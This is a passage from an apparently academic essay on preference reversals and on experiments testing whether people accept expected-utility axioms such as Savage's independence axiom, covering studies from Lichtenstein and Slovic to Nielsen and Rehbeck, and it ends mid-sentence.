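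In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, Lichtenstein began by reminding the student of his choices, which he did not doubt, and of his final bids. He would not change his bid for B, but thought he might move his bid for A by 25 or 50 points. She then asked whether it bothered him that he had bid more for A although he would rather play B. He said it did not. He would take B every time because he would almost never lose, whereas with A he would lose about two times in three. When she asked why he had bid less for B, he replied that he had bid as high as he could. He found the pattern "kind of strange" and thought it reflected badly on his reasoning, but he had no qualms about it.

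Lichtenstein then told him that some people would not consider his pattern reasonable. He could see why, but when she asked whether he would change anything to make it reasonable, he answered that it already was. She asked whether she could persuade him that it was irrational. He doubted it but invited her to try.

Lichtenstein argued that the student was contradicting himself by choosing B but valuing A more. He began to agree, then suggested that perhaps he just liked to go with the sure thing, which explains why he chose B but not why he priced A higher. Lichtenstein then proposed that he lower his bid for A below 400, so that he would both prefer B and value it more. He refused because A was not worth less to him.

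### The money pump

Lichtenstein then walked him through the money pump, getting his agreement at each step:

1. He buys Bet A from her for 550 points, which is what he says it is worth.
2. He trades Bet A for Bet B, which he would rather play.
3. He sells Bet B back to her for 401 points, one more than his own price.

He now has no bets and 149 fewer points (550 − 401) than when he began. If he sticks to his answers, she can repeat the trades as often as she likes.

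The student had noticed during the trades that he was losing money. He joked about his good reasoning, said he saw her point, and agreed that his answers did not fit together. He said he would need much more time to think but might change something.

The money pump assumes that the student would buy a bet at his selling price, and he could have questioned that assumption. Students in the real-money experiment gave selling prices, and this student also spoke of 399 points as a price at which he would "part with" Bet A. Someone who wants at least 550 points to give up a bet may not be willing to pay 550 to get it. The student agreed to buy at that price when Lichtenstein asked, so the pump worked against the answers he gave her in the interview, but it would not work against everyone whose selling prices conflict with their choices.

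The pump also doesn't show that any particular answer is mistaken. The student's loss depends on his price for A, his preference for B and his price for B together. He could stop it by changing any one of them enough, or by refusing to trade once he saw what was happening.

### The repairs, and why none of them suited him

In principle, the student could have made his answers agree in three simple ways, but only two were realistic. The third was to raise his price for B above 550, when B could pay at most 400 points, the amount he had already bid for it. Even 400 was generous, since a player who turns down 399 points to play B can gain at most one more point and may lose 100.

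| Repair | Bet ranked first | Who raised it | The student's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the price of A below 400 | B | Lichtenstein, before and after the pump | Refused at first. Later said he would look at this price first, but that 399 would not be a genuine price |
| Choose A instead of B | A | The student, after the pump | Said he would not be happier playing A |
| Raise the price of B above the price of A | B | Nobody proposed it outright, though the student wondered whether to look at B | Had already said he could not bid higher |

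After the pump, the student said that he would leave B as it was and either take A or reconsider the 550. He leaned towards the second option but said he really did not know. Lichtenstein told him that if he changed only that price, he would have to lower it to 399 or less. He answered that this would be "just to make myself look rational", since he would not really part with the bet for 399 points. He said that perhaps he should look at B or change his choice to A instead. She asked whether he could honestly be happier playing A, and he said no, he would be happier with B because it made him a sure winner. Lichtenstein then gave up, saying that she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

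The student ended with the answers he started with, so his idealised preferences under the proposal still conflict. He was firm that he would rather play B, so a friend who had to give him one of the two bets could reasonably choose B. But he was nearly as firm that A was worth more than 399 points. To conclude that B is his idealised preference, the friend would have to decide that the student's choice of which bet to play matters more than his selling prices, and the student never accepted that.

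The pressure on the student makes his refusal more informative. Lichtenstein told him that she was pushing him very hard, and she twice directed him towards lowering the price of A. If he had given in, it would be hard to tell whether he had changed his mind or only wanted to satisfy her. He didn't give in, even after admitting that his answers conflicted.

Lichtenstein left out one explanation that might have helped him. Early in the interview, he justified his price of 550 for A by saying that he had about a one-third chance of winning and that 550 was about a third of the prize. This calculation ignores the 25/36 chance of losing 150 points, which lowers the bet's average value by about 104 points. The 1971 paper describes other participants who ignored the amount to lose in the same way. If she had pointed this out, he would have had a reason of his own to lower the price. His method,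 done correctly, gives about 385, which is below 399, so he could have kept his choice of B and satisfied her demand for consistency without feeling that he was faking a number. He might also have replied that he would still want more than 385 points for a shot at 1,600, which would be coherent. We can't tell from the interview which reply he would have given, because she explained only how his answers related to each other, not how he had arrived at them.

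### What causes reversals, and what an adviser should therefore say

Pointing out the missing loss makes sense if the student's price was the mistake. Researchers have argued for decades about whether pricing errors are the usual cause of conflicts between bids and choices.

In their 1990 study, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman distinguished mistaken prices from circular preferences by adding a sure amount of money to each pair of options. The student would similarly choose between each bet and a sum between his two prices, say 450 points. He should take 450 points over B, which can never pay that much. If he also takes 450 points over A, then by his own choices A is worth less than 450 to him, and his price of 550 was too high. If he takes A instead, his preferences are circular, because he prefers A to 450 points, 450 points to B, and B to A. His prices would then accurately reflect those intransitive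 preferences.

Tversky and colleagues attributed nearly two-thirds of the gambling reversals they classified to overpricing the long shot, and no more than 10% to intransitivity. They reached a similar conclusion about delayed payments. People often choose a smaller sum that arrives sooner but put a higher cash value on a larger sum that arrives later, and about 15% of those reversals fitted intransitivity.

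Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, object that the method could classify a reversal only when the sure amount, which the experimenters had fixed in advance, fell between a person's two prices. In the study of delayed payments, 104 of 296 reversals met this condition. The method also could not detect people who overpriced both options.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary person who chooses the sooner payment over the later one. Her choices between each payment and immediate cash show that the later payment is worth £925 to her and the sooner one £875. Her choices therefore run in a circle at £900, because she takes the later payment over £900, £900 over the sooner payment, and the sooner payment over the later one. But when someone asks her to state values, she inflates both, giving £1,250 for the later payment and £1,150 for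 the sooner one. The 1990 method would test her with an amount between those figures, such as £1,200. She would take £1,200 over either payment, so the experimenters would record that she had overpriced the later one and would miss the circle at £900.

To avoid this, Li and Loomes used a wide range of cash amounts and asked every question four times. Participants chose between £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years, and between each of these payments and immediate sums from £400 to £1,400. They also stated how much cash today would be as good as each payment. All the payments were hypothetical.

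Li and Loomes could compare the answers of 102 people. Of these, 47 usually chose the sooner payment but stated a higher value for the later one, and one person did the opposite. Li and Loomes then ignored the stated values and worked out what each payment was worth from choices alone. If stated values were the whole problem, the pattern should have largely disappeared, but 38 people still showed it and 2 showed the opposite. When they treated differences of £25 or less as ties, the counts were 29 and 1. Most of these people were therefore inconsistent within their choices. Stated values added to the problem because people gave higher values for both payments than their choices implied, and raised the later one more.

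The pattern looks different for gambles. Loomes and Pogrebna had earlier used a similar method with 184 people, who chose between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12 for real payouts. When values were worked out from repeated choices, 12 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. When people stated their values, 117 showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. In 85 cases, a person valued the £50 gamble at more than £12 but chose the £12 gamble all eight times. The 1968 student had done much the same when he valued A at 550 points but repeatedly chose a bet that could win him no more than 400.

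This evidence favours Tversky and colleagues for bets like the student's, but counts strongly against them for delayed payments. An adviser therefore can't assume every reversal has the same cause.

Even for gambles, calling a price too high treats choices as the standard. Loomes and Pogrebna do this for convenience but remain agnostic about which answers reveal a true preference. Li and Loomes give a reason to doubt this standard. On average, their participants' choices valued £1,600 in a year and a half at about £879 today, as if they demanded a return of 49% a year. The values they stated implied about 18%, which is closer to returns in ordinary economic life. Perhaps people state sensible values but are too impatient when they choose.

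An adviser would tell the student something different under each diagnosis. If the adviser thinks that large prizes inflate prices, he will explain that people start from the prize and don't adjust far enough. The student would then naturally lower his price for A, which leaves B ranked first. If the adviser thinks that people attend too much to the chance of winning when they choose, he will ask the student to look again at the 1,600 points, and the student would naturally switch to A. If the adviser thinks that the student's preferences are circular, he can only lay out the circle and ask which preference to give up, which doesn't favour either bet.

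The adviser could narrow the options by asking the student to choose between 450 points and Bet A, preferably several times, before explaining anything. If the student kept taking the points, his choices would be evidence against his own price. Lichtenstein never asked him to make this choice. Someone who distrusts choices would distrust this one too, but the diagnosis would at least rest on the student's answers instead of on what most people do.

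### Trading against people's reversals

Lichtenstein only described the money pump, but other experimenters have carried it out. They bought and sold bets at the prices people stated, so that those whose prices conflicted with their choices lost money. Economists call such trading arbitrage.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, were among the first to study how arbitrage affects preference reversals. The reversals became smaller in money terms, but many remained. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reported that reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds of losing trades. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality Spillovers*, also found that arbitrage reduced reversals. Their participants mostly lowered the prices they put on the riskier bets and kept their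 choices.

People who discovered that their answers were losing them money quickly made them consistent by changing the prices that Tversky and colleagues had blamed. This seems to support both the proposal and the overpricing diagnosis, but the student's case suggests that trial and error could also explain it. Each round, he loses the difference between his price for A and what he gets for B. If he lowers his price for A from 550 to 450, his loss falls from 149 points to 49, and at 400 it disappears. So a person who knows only that he keeps losing, and who bids a little less each time, will drift towards consistency without ever noticing the conflict. Switching his choice would also end the losses, but he would have to work out that the trade in the middle was part of the problem. Trial and error therefore favours lower prices even if nothing was wrong with the original ones. This explanation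 also fits the finding of Berg and colleagues, because a smaller gap between prices reduces the loss while leaving the reversal in place.

A price that stops the experimenter from taking someone's points may differ from the price at which he would be equally happy to keep the bet or sell it. The student drew this distinction when he said that 399 points would only make him look rational. If Lichtenstein had been taking real points from him, he might well have bid 399 after a round or two, and an observer would have counted him as having corrected his mistake.

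Some evidence suggests that participants learn something that persists without the threat of loss. Cherry and colleagues gave participants a second set of decisions alongside the first, in which nobody traded against them, and reversals declined there too. Loss avoidance alone would not explain that decline, since there were no losses to avoid. But a participant could carry over a rule of thumb, such as bidding less for long shots, without understanding why his earlier answers conflicted. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could ask participants afterwards to explain the conflict, then offer them a sure amount just above their new price in place of the bet. Someone who now valued the bet less would take the money, while someone who had lowered his price only to protect himself would often keep the bet.

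Drawing on Tversky's earlier work on intransitive choices, Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 paper also gives a reason to ignore the pump. Rough pricing methods save effort and usually produce results not much worse than careful ones. People who use them assume that the world "is not designed to take advantage" of their approximations, and outside an experiment they are usually right. A person who keeps both answers for this reason has understood the explanation and decided that consistency isn't worth the effort.

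## Readers are given arguments for and against independence

An interviewer questioned Lichtenstein's student and MacCrimmon's executives, and could have steered their answers. To reduce this risk, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments in *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974). Participants made their choices, read an argument for the opposite behaviour, and chose again. Those who had violated Savage's axiom read only a case for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read only a case for violating it.

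The test also fills a gap in an older argument. In 1952, Milton Friedman and Savage claimed that an axiom's intuitive appeal is indirect evidence that people obey it, because nobody would deliberately break a rule she finds compelling. Chris Starmer objected in 2005 that a judgement about a rule proves nothing about behaviour unless something connects the two. Having a person choose again straight after she reads the case for a rule provides that connection, as long as she has understood it.

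### The Ellsberg problem

Slovic and Tversky used a version of Allais's problem and a second problem from Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* took up the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which numerical probabilities can represent, and uncertainty, which they cannot.

In the best-known version of his problem, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between a bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black. She then chooses between a bet that pays $100 on red or yellow and one that pays $100 on black or yellow. Many people choose red the first time and black or yellow the second. These are the bets with known chances of winning, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90.

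No estimate of the number of black balls justifies both choices. Someone who prefers betting on red to betting on black should think that black has a probability below 1/3, but someone who prefers black or yellow to red or yellow should think that black's probability is above 1/3. Together, the choices violate Savage's axiom because a yellow ball pays the same under both bets in each choice, so it should not affect which bet the person prefers.

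Savage therefore argues that, in both problems, a person should ignore whatever the two options share. Someone who makes the usual choices can resist this argument in Allais's problem by appealing to the value of certainty, and in Ellsberg's problem by saying that she dislikes betting on unknown odds.

Violations persisted after participants read the arguments, and in the Allais problem they remained the most common pattern. By Gilboa's test, this is evidence that rationality does not require obeying the axiom. But Slovic and Tversky had only 29 participants, so each person who changed their mind moved the totals by more than three percentage points, and the choices were hypothetical.

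### Humphrey and Kruse repeat the test with money

Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, ran the Allais part of the test again with 147 volunteers from the University of Osnabrück's participant pool. Each participant made 30 choices between gambles in random order, two of which made up the Allais problem. They then saw those two choices again, with an argument against what they had chosen, and repeated them. A computer picked one of each participant's 32 choices at random and paid them according to the gamble they had taken, so both their first and revised answers could affect their pay. Participants earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for taking part.

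Because of the pandemic, the sessions took place in online meeting rooms, which might have made participants careless. Humphrey and Kruse therefore took the other 28 choices from six well-known studies to check whether participants behaved as people do in a laboratory. In 9 of 12 tests, they found significant violations of expected utility theory like those in the original studies.

They introduced each argument as the way some economists would interpret the participant's choices. They told her that she did not have to do as the economists suggested and that there were no right or wrong answers. This is much gentler than Lichtenstein's interview and comes close to a fair explanation as defined earlier.

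The gambles were shown as strips of lottery tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble a person took. Participants therefore saw something like Savage's ticket table before anyone argued for his axiom. Even so, 60 of the 147 violated the axiom in their first answers.

There are two ways to violate it. One is the Allais pair, which corresponds to Gambles 1 and 4 in Savage's version: the safer gamble in one problem and the riskier gamble in the other. The opposite pair corresponds to Gambles 2 and 3, and Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument in its favour. The published counts give the following picture:

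| First answers | Argument read | Obeyed the axiom afterwards | Chose the Allais pair afterwards | Chose the opposite pair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the axiom (87 people) | For the Allais pair | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated the axiom (60 people) | For the axiom | 32 | 19 | 9 |

The total number of violations hardly changed, from 60 to 61. The two kinds of violation were about equally common in the first answers, but after the arguments the Allais pair outnumbered the opposite pair by 50 to 11. The arguments produced a systematic Allais paradox in a group that had not shown one. Humphrey and Kruse compare this with work on markets, where trading experience can remove some inconsistencies and create others.

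An adviser can more easily help the 17 people who chose the Allais pair both times than Lichtenstein's student, who ranked the same two bets in opposite ways. Someone who keeps the Allais pair has given only one ranking of each pair of gambles, and her answers conflict only if she should follow independence. If she has understood the case for independence and rejected it, the adviser can get her the safer gamble in one problem and the riskier one in the other.

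### Which argument persuaded more people

Humphrey and Kruse conclude that the argument for Allais's position was systematically more persuasive than the argument for Savage's. 31 people moved from obeying the axiom to choosing the Allais pair, while only 16 moved the other way, a statistically significant difference.

This comparison doesn't account for how many people read each argument. Of the 87 people who read the argument for the Allais pair, 31 (36%) switched to it. Of the 60 who read the argument for the axiom, 32 (53%) then obeyed it. Even among those who had started with the Allais pair, the published counts imply that between 38% and 48% switched to obeying the axiom. So Savage's argument persuaded at least as large a share of its readers. More people moved towards Allais's position largely because more people read the argument for it.

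Humphrey and Kruse had no comparison group that repeated the choices without reading anything, so some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the arguments. If people who had violated the axiom answered both problems again by tossing a coin, about half would obey it, since two of the four possible pairs of answers are consistent with it. In the study, 53% did. People probably do not choose by tossing coins, but the 32 switches are weak evidence that Savage's argument convinced anyone. Reconsidering may have been enough to change their answers. Herweg and colleagues review several experiments in which people revisited earlier choices without any lesson about the axioms, and report that consistency with expected utility theory tended to rise.

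The evidence that Allais's argument had an effect is better. Of the people who had obeyed the axiom at first, 31 moved to the Allais pair and 2 to the opposite pair. If they had merely answered carelessly the second time, these numbers should have been about equal, because the two pairs had been similarly common in the first round of answers.

The readers might still have been deferring to the economists instead of agreeing with them. Humphrey and Kruse doubt this, partly because one argument had a significantly higher success rate than the other (53% against 36%). If people were simply doing as the text suggested, the rates should have been the same. This rules out only the crudest demand effect, in which people respond solely to the experimenter's apparent wishes. A reader could be partly persuaded and partly deferential, and the two groups also differed before they read anything.

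Their other reason comes from Kruse's 2022 doctoral thesis. She gave some participants only the argument against their first choices and gave others both arguments. People were no more likely to switch after reading one argument than after reading both. Two opposing arguments don't clearly show participants what the experimenter wants, so if people were switching to please her, fewer should have switched in that group. The result counts against a large demand effect, although random switching would also have produced similar rates in both groups.

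The arguments were also unequal in that someone who accepts Allais's argument knows exactly what to choose, while the sure-thing principle, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out, does not determine which consistent pair is right. Humphrey and Kruse's analysis of who switched counts both consistent pairs as obeying the principle, so, like MacCrimmon's, it does not show which gamble the people who switched came to prefer.

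Readers were given no argument for the opposite pair, and Humphrey and Kruse acknowledge that this could favour the appearance of an Allais paradox. People read reasons to obey the axiom or reasons to choose the Allais pair, so one would expect them to move towards those answers. A deliberately poor argument for the opposite pair would have been a useful comparison. If a third of readers had followed that too, the 31 switches to the Allais pair would be little evidence of the merits of Allais's argument.

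### Whether a written argument is enough

Harman et al. (2015) note that defenders of expected utility theory have often blamed Allais-type choices on poor understanding, thoughtless participants or incompetent investigators. Giving participants a written argument makes it harder to claim that they had never seen the case for the axiom, but does not show that they understood it. Humphrey and Kruse asked only about gender, age and studies after the repeated choices, so the 28 people who violated the axiom both times could include some who rejected Savage's reasoning and others who did not follow it.

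A reader may agree that the shared tickets are irrelevant but fail to apply this to her own choice. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) suggests that independence is one of the harder axioms to apply because it involves compound gambles, in which one gamble leads to another. People may therefore fail to recognise a violation even after someone shows it to them. This explanation fits Humphrey and Kruse's design less well, because the ticket strips let people see the shared outcomes without working through a compound gamble.

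Bayle and colleagues also describe persistent violations of independence as a rejection of the axiom. If a woman keeps the Allais pair because she rejects the axiom, her revised answers are good evidence of what she wants, but if she keeps it because she could not follow the argument, she has not yet been consulted in any useful sense.

Researchers could separate the cases by asking each participant to restate the argument, apply it to a new pair of gambles and say where she thinks it goes wrong. A participant who objects that the shared tickets matter because they make a prize certain has understood Savage's argument and disagrees with it. Asking for these answers in writing, after the final choices, would avoid most of the risk of steering people.

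Another problem is that participants repeated the Allais choices right after reading about them and were not asked again a week later. The session lasted up to 45 minutes and included 32 choices. A large minority, 65 of 147, switched between obeying the axiom and violating it, which suggests that many did not hold their original answers firmly. They may not have held the new ones firmly either, since a person who abandons a pattern of choices after one argument might return to it after hearing the reply.

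The people who changed nothing are more likely to have settled preferences. Whether they obeyed the axiom or chose the Allais pair, they kept their choices after reading an argument against them. But one unchanged answer is weak evidence, because someone who ignores the text will also tend to repeat her answer.

### Why studies that begin with a rule may differ

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people to endorse general rules before choosing between gambles. People who later broke a rule more often changed their choices than gave up the rule. Humphrey and Kruse offer several explanations for why their own results differ.

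One difference between the studies is how they explained the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented it in general terms, without reference to any particular gamble, and Humphrey and Kruse suggest that this may have contributed to the greater conformity afterwards. Their own participants read about the axiom alongside two actual gambles and could see what they would give up by following it. A person may find it obvious that shared outcomes should not matter, but feel differently when ignoring them means giving up a gamble she likes. Humphrey and Kruse call for a controlled comparison of the two kinds of explanation.

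They also think it matters whether the violation can be defended. They know of no defence for the opposite pair, and people who began with it mostly moved to obeying the axiom, as if correcting a mistake. If the violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study were similarly hard to defend, people would have had little reason to stand by them.

Humphrey and Kruse's own data support this only modestly. Their counts imply that at least 59% of the people who started with the opposite pair later obeyed the axiom, compared with at most 48% of those who started with the Allais pair. The gap is in the right direction, but with about 30 people in each group, an 11-point difference could easily be due to chance. The true gap may be larger, since 59% is a minimum and 48% is a maximum.

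Humphrey and Kruse continued the work in *The normative force of Savage's axiom and the Allais paradoxes* (2025). They had announced a follow-up on common-ratio problems, which test independence without relying on a shared prize, like the earlier choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45. Herweg and colleagues summarise the 2024 and 2025 studies as showing that participants often kept choices that violated the axiom and regarded them as reasonable in the circumstances. Humphrey and Meickmann had found similar results in 2022 when they used the method to test stationarity, the principle that a preference between two dated payments should not change when both move equally far into the future.

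The 2025 paper adds an objection to how Nielsen and Rehbeck selected their evidence. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had endorsed a rule and then broken it. This excluded anyone who declined to endorse independence, violated it and would have gone on violating it, which is the sort of person Allais had in mind. Humphrey and Kruse argue that leaving such people out biases the conclusion in the axiom's favour. Herweg and colleagues tested this on their own data. When they excluded people who had not endorsed an axiom at the start, the share of clearly classifiable violations that looked intentional fell by about 30 percentage points.

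The disagreement about independence may also be smaller than it appears. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time and found no robust evidence that people regarded their violations of independence as mistakes, though they did for transitivity. If that is right, the general tendency to correct violations came mainly from other axioms, and the way Humphrey and Kruse explained independence may not be why their results differed.

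## People endorse a rule and then see that they broke it

People who read arguments for an axiom learned about it from someone else, after they had already broken it. Nielsen and Rehbeck instead began by asking people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They then gave them choices that make it easy to break those rules, and finally showed them each conflict. A participant who revised her choices was therefore following a rule she had already endorsed. Nielsen and Rehbeck hoped this would make people less likely to revise out of embarrassment in front of an expert.

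They call a violation a mistake if the person would not maintain it once she understood the full implications of the axiom and her choices. This is close to Gilboa's test, but it relies on what people change rather than how uneasy they feel.

### Rules in coloured circles

The laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who earned about $14 for an hour. In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a pattern of coloured circles. A circle could stand for any gamble with prizes between $0 and $30. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant chose one colour over a second and the second over a third, the experimenters would choose the first over the third for her. She could accept the rule or make that last choice herself.

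Her answer could affect her payment, because dice determined at the end which one of her decisions counted. If it was a decision about a rule, she faced gambles she had not seen before and made the choices that the rule starts from. If she had accepted the rule, the experimenters then applied it to those choices, and otherwise she finished choosing herself. The instructions told her to accept only rules that would always be best for her, whatever the colours stood for, and she had to wait 30 seconds before answering.

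Two of the six rules were transitivity and independence. The other four were:

- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** Anyone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. A diner who orders fish from a menu of fish, steak and pasta should not switch to steak because the pasta has run out.
- **First-order stochastic dominance:** If, for every sum of money, A gives at least as good a chance as B of winning more than that sum, and for some sum a better one, a person should choose A. Allais included this rule in his own definition of rationality.
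- **Branch independence:** If two gambles share a chance of the same outcome, replacing that outcome with another one in both gambles should not change which of them a person prefers. Savage broke this rule at lunch when he chose Gambles 1 and 4.
- **Consistency:** Anyone who chooses A over B should choose A over B every time.

High acceptance of these rules would prove little if participants accepted whatever they saw. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore paired each axiom with a control axiom that has the same premises but the opposite conclusion. Under the control axiom for transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C receives C instead of A. The control axioms had the same layout and payment as the real ones, so a participant who accepted rules to please the experimenters, to save effort or because the circles confused her should have accepted them too. The experiment also included six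 meaningless rules, which made the pairs harder to spot. In one, a choice between two gambles determined the choice between two unrelated gambles.

Participants accepted the axioms far more often than the control axioms, with average acceptance rates of about 85% and about 11%. Rates for the axioms ranged from 82% for branch independence to 90% for stochastic dominance, and rates for the control axioms ranged from 5% to 15%. Sixty per cent of participants accepted all six axioms, and 65% accepted no control axiom.

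Some of the real axioms' appeal may have come from being shown alongside absurd alternatives, which critics suspect make ordinary rules look better, as Herweg and colleagues report. The instructions also slightly nudged participants towards accepting the independence axiom. To explain how mixtures of gambles work, Nielsen and Rehbeck used the example that someone who prefers black to grey might prefer a mix of the two to grey alone, which is a special case of independence, and added that many people would find this a desirable rule. The nudge can't have mattered much, because participants accepted independence about as often as most of the other axioms.

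### Thirty-three choices and a chance to revise

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices, each between two or three gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck modelled the gambles on earlier experiments that had produced many violations. One set tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives with a decoy:

- Gamble A: a 40% chance of $6
- Gamble B: a 20% chance of $10
- Gamble C: a 20% chance of $7

Suppose someone is choosing among options A, B and C, and C is plainly worse than B. Including C makes B look attractive. If they choose B from all three but A when C is missing, they have broken the rule that removing an option they didn't choose shouldn't change their choice.

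Accepting an axiom did not help people obey it. People who had accepted an axiom broke it in 30% of the questions that tested it, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the people who had accepted stochastic dominance, 85% broke it at least once in four questions.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict on a separate screen, with the rule, their own choices in colour and a written explanation saying only that the rule would have led to a different choice. The wording was the same for conflicts with control axioms. Unlike Lichtenstein's student, participants were not told that their answers were irrational. They could drop the rule, change any of their choices, do both, or leave everything alone, and the instructions said they were "under no obligation" to make the rules and choices agree. A dice roll could select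 either a first or a revised answer for payment.

Participants who had accepted an axiom broke it 468 times in total. In 47% of these cases they changed their gambles to fit the axiom, in 13% they dropped the axiom and kept their gambles, and in 37% they left the conflict as it was. The few remaining cases were changes that did not fit any of these descriptions. The totals hide large differences between the axioms:

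| Axiom | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the axiom | Changed gambles to fit the axiom | Changed gambles to fit its control axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 43% of 7 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 0% of 22 |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 25% of 8 |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 24% of 29 |
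| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 44% of 16 |

*The last column covers people who had accepted the control axiom and then broken it.*

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a conflict as a recognised mistake if the person resolved it. By this standard, 79% of recognised mistakes were in people's choices of gambles, and the rest were in their choice of axiom. When people resolved conflicts with control axioms, they changed their gambles only 36% of the time and usually dropped the axiom instead. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the standard axioms can be mistakes, but explicitly decline to say that they generally are.

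The overall share of violations that people fixed by changing their gambles, 47%, depends heavily on the choice of questions. Stochastic dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations, because four questions tested it and people who had accepted it broke it in about half of their answers. People were least inclined to fix these violations by changing their gambles. If each axiom counted equally, the overall share would be 57%.

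The transitivity figure also gives little evidence about how someone would respond if an adviser showed her a real circle among her preferences. Of the 41 violations, 32 came from one series of questions, in which participants chose between a gamble (a 75% chance of $25, otherwise $5) and sure amounts that rose from $14 to $16.50 in steps of 50 cents. A person who takes $14.50 over the gamble but takes the gamble over $15 has circular preferences, given that she prefers $15 to $14.50. In 22 of the 32 cases, people changed their answers so that they switched from the gamble to the money only once, but they may just have wavered at first where the two options seemed about equally good. The other two transitivity questions were more likely to reveal circular preferences that someone really held, but they produced only nine violations, and in five of those people changed their choices of gamble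 to fit the rule.

### What the revisions leave open

Stochastic dominance allows only one answer to each question, so anyone who revises her choice to satisfy it must pick the better gamble. There are usually at least two ways to satisfy the other rules, as with Savage's axiom, and Nielsen and Rehbeck do not report which way people chose. They note that they could have compared first and revised answers to see, for example, whether people became more cautious, but the result would not have been representative because they had picked the questions to provoke violations. Their data therefore show much more about how often people wanted to be consistent than about which gambles they preferred.

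Nielsen and Rehbeck also let people revise their choices only where those choices conflicted with a rule. They considered letting people reconsider choices that already fitted a rule, which would have shown how often answers change on a second look, but they expected this to tire participants. The control axioms partly make up for the missing comparison, since people who change their answers carelessly should also do so when the rule is absurd.

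In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants chose repeatedly between gambles without being told about the axioms. The share who violated independence fell only from 32% to 25%. In their last 15 decisions, a third of participants still violated contraction consistency, another name for the rule about irrelevant alternatives. These figures count people rather than violations, so they can't be compared directly with the 78% in the table. But they suggest that practice alone leaves many of these conflicts in place, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants repaired so many because they could see them.

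### An online test of independence and its opposite

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated a shorter version of the experiment with 500 college-educated Americans recruited through the online platform Prolific. This time they concentrated on independence, which they considered the most complex of the six axioms. They also simplified the last stage by asking participants directly whether they still wanted the rule, and whether they wanted to keep their original gambles or have the ones the rule implied.

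Three quarters of participants accepted independence and one quarter accepted its opposite. But once they saw their conflicts, they treated the two rules almost identically:

| Rule that the person accepted and broke | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed gambles to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

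If people are as willing to change their gambles for a rule that makes no sense as for independence, the fact that 31% did so for independence is poor evidence that they saw their choices as mistakes. Many of them may have followed whichever rule they were shown. The laboratory figures for the two rules, 34% and 24%, also did not differ significantly.

The comparison is not quite fair to independence, however, because the people who accepted its opposite tended to score lower on questions that checked whether participants had understood the instructions. They may have changed their gambles out of confusion, while those who accepted independence changed theirs because they agreed with it, so the two percentages could match by coincidence. Comparing rules within the same people avoids this problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in the laboratory for participants who had accepted both an axiom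 and its control. These people changed their gambles in 40% of the cases where they had broken the axiom and 19% of those where they had broken the control. But that comparison pools all six axioms, so it doesn't show whether the difference holds for independence in particular.

Online participants also answered ten questions from or modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check an answer that comes quickly to mind but is wrong. After violating independence, participants who scored below average changed their gambles in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their gambles in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. The difference between the groups was not significant.

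The more reflective participants were as willing to give up the independence axiom as to correct their gambles. This fits poorly with the view that people break independence only because they haven't thought hard enough, since on that view these participants should have been the keenest to correct their gambles. The less reflective participants may have changed their gambles because it was easier. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that these are only correlations, and they found no similar pattern for the opposite of independence.

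The time people took is also hard to interpret. Those who changed their gambles to fit independence made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. A quick answer may indicate a strong preference for the axiom, or little thought. One participant wrote that the choices they had switched were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". This person used the rule to settle choices on which they had no firm preference. The revised answer was sincere, and the person may well have been glad of the help, but the consultation probably did not uncover a preference they already had. If the screen had shown a different sensible rule, they might have settled the same choices differently.

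### Bayle, Dubois and Varaine check the result

Other researchers quickly adopted the idea that violations are mistakes. Bayle and colleagues reviewed 86 papers that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck and found that 55 use the study as evidence or motivation for this idea. Very few examine whether it holds for every axiom. Bayle and colleagues therefore reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment on the rule about irrelevant alternatives.

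They reproduced all the main results with the original code and found no errors in it. Their objections concern the statistics. Nielsen and Rehbeck treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. The original analysis also gave more weight to participants who broke many rules and to axioms with many questions.

To correct for this, Bayle and colleagues calculated a revision rate for each person and each rule she had accepted and broken. If *v* is the share of questions on which she broke the rule at first, and *w* is the share left after subtracting the violations that she repaired by changing her gambles, then

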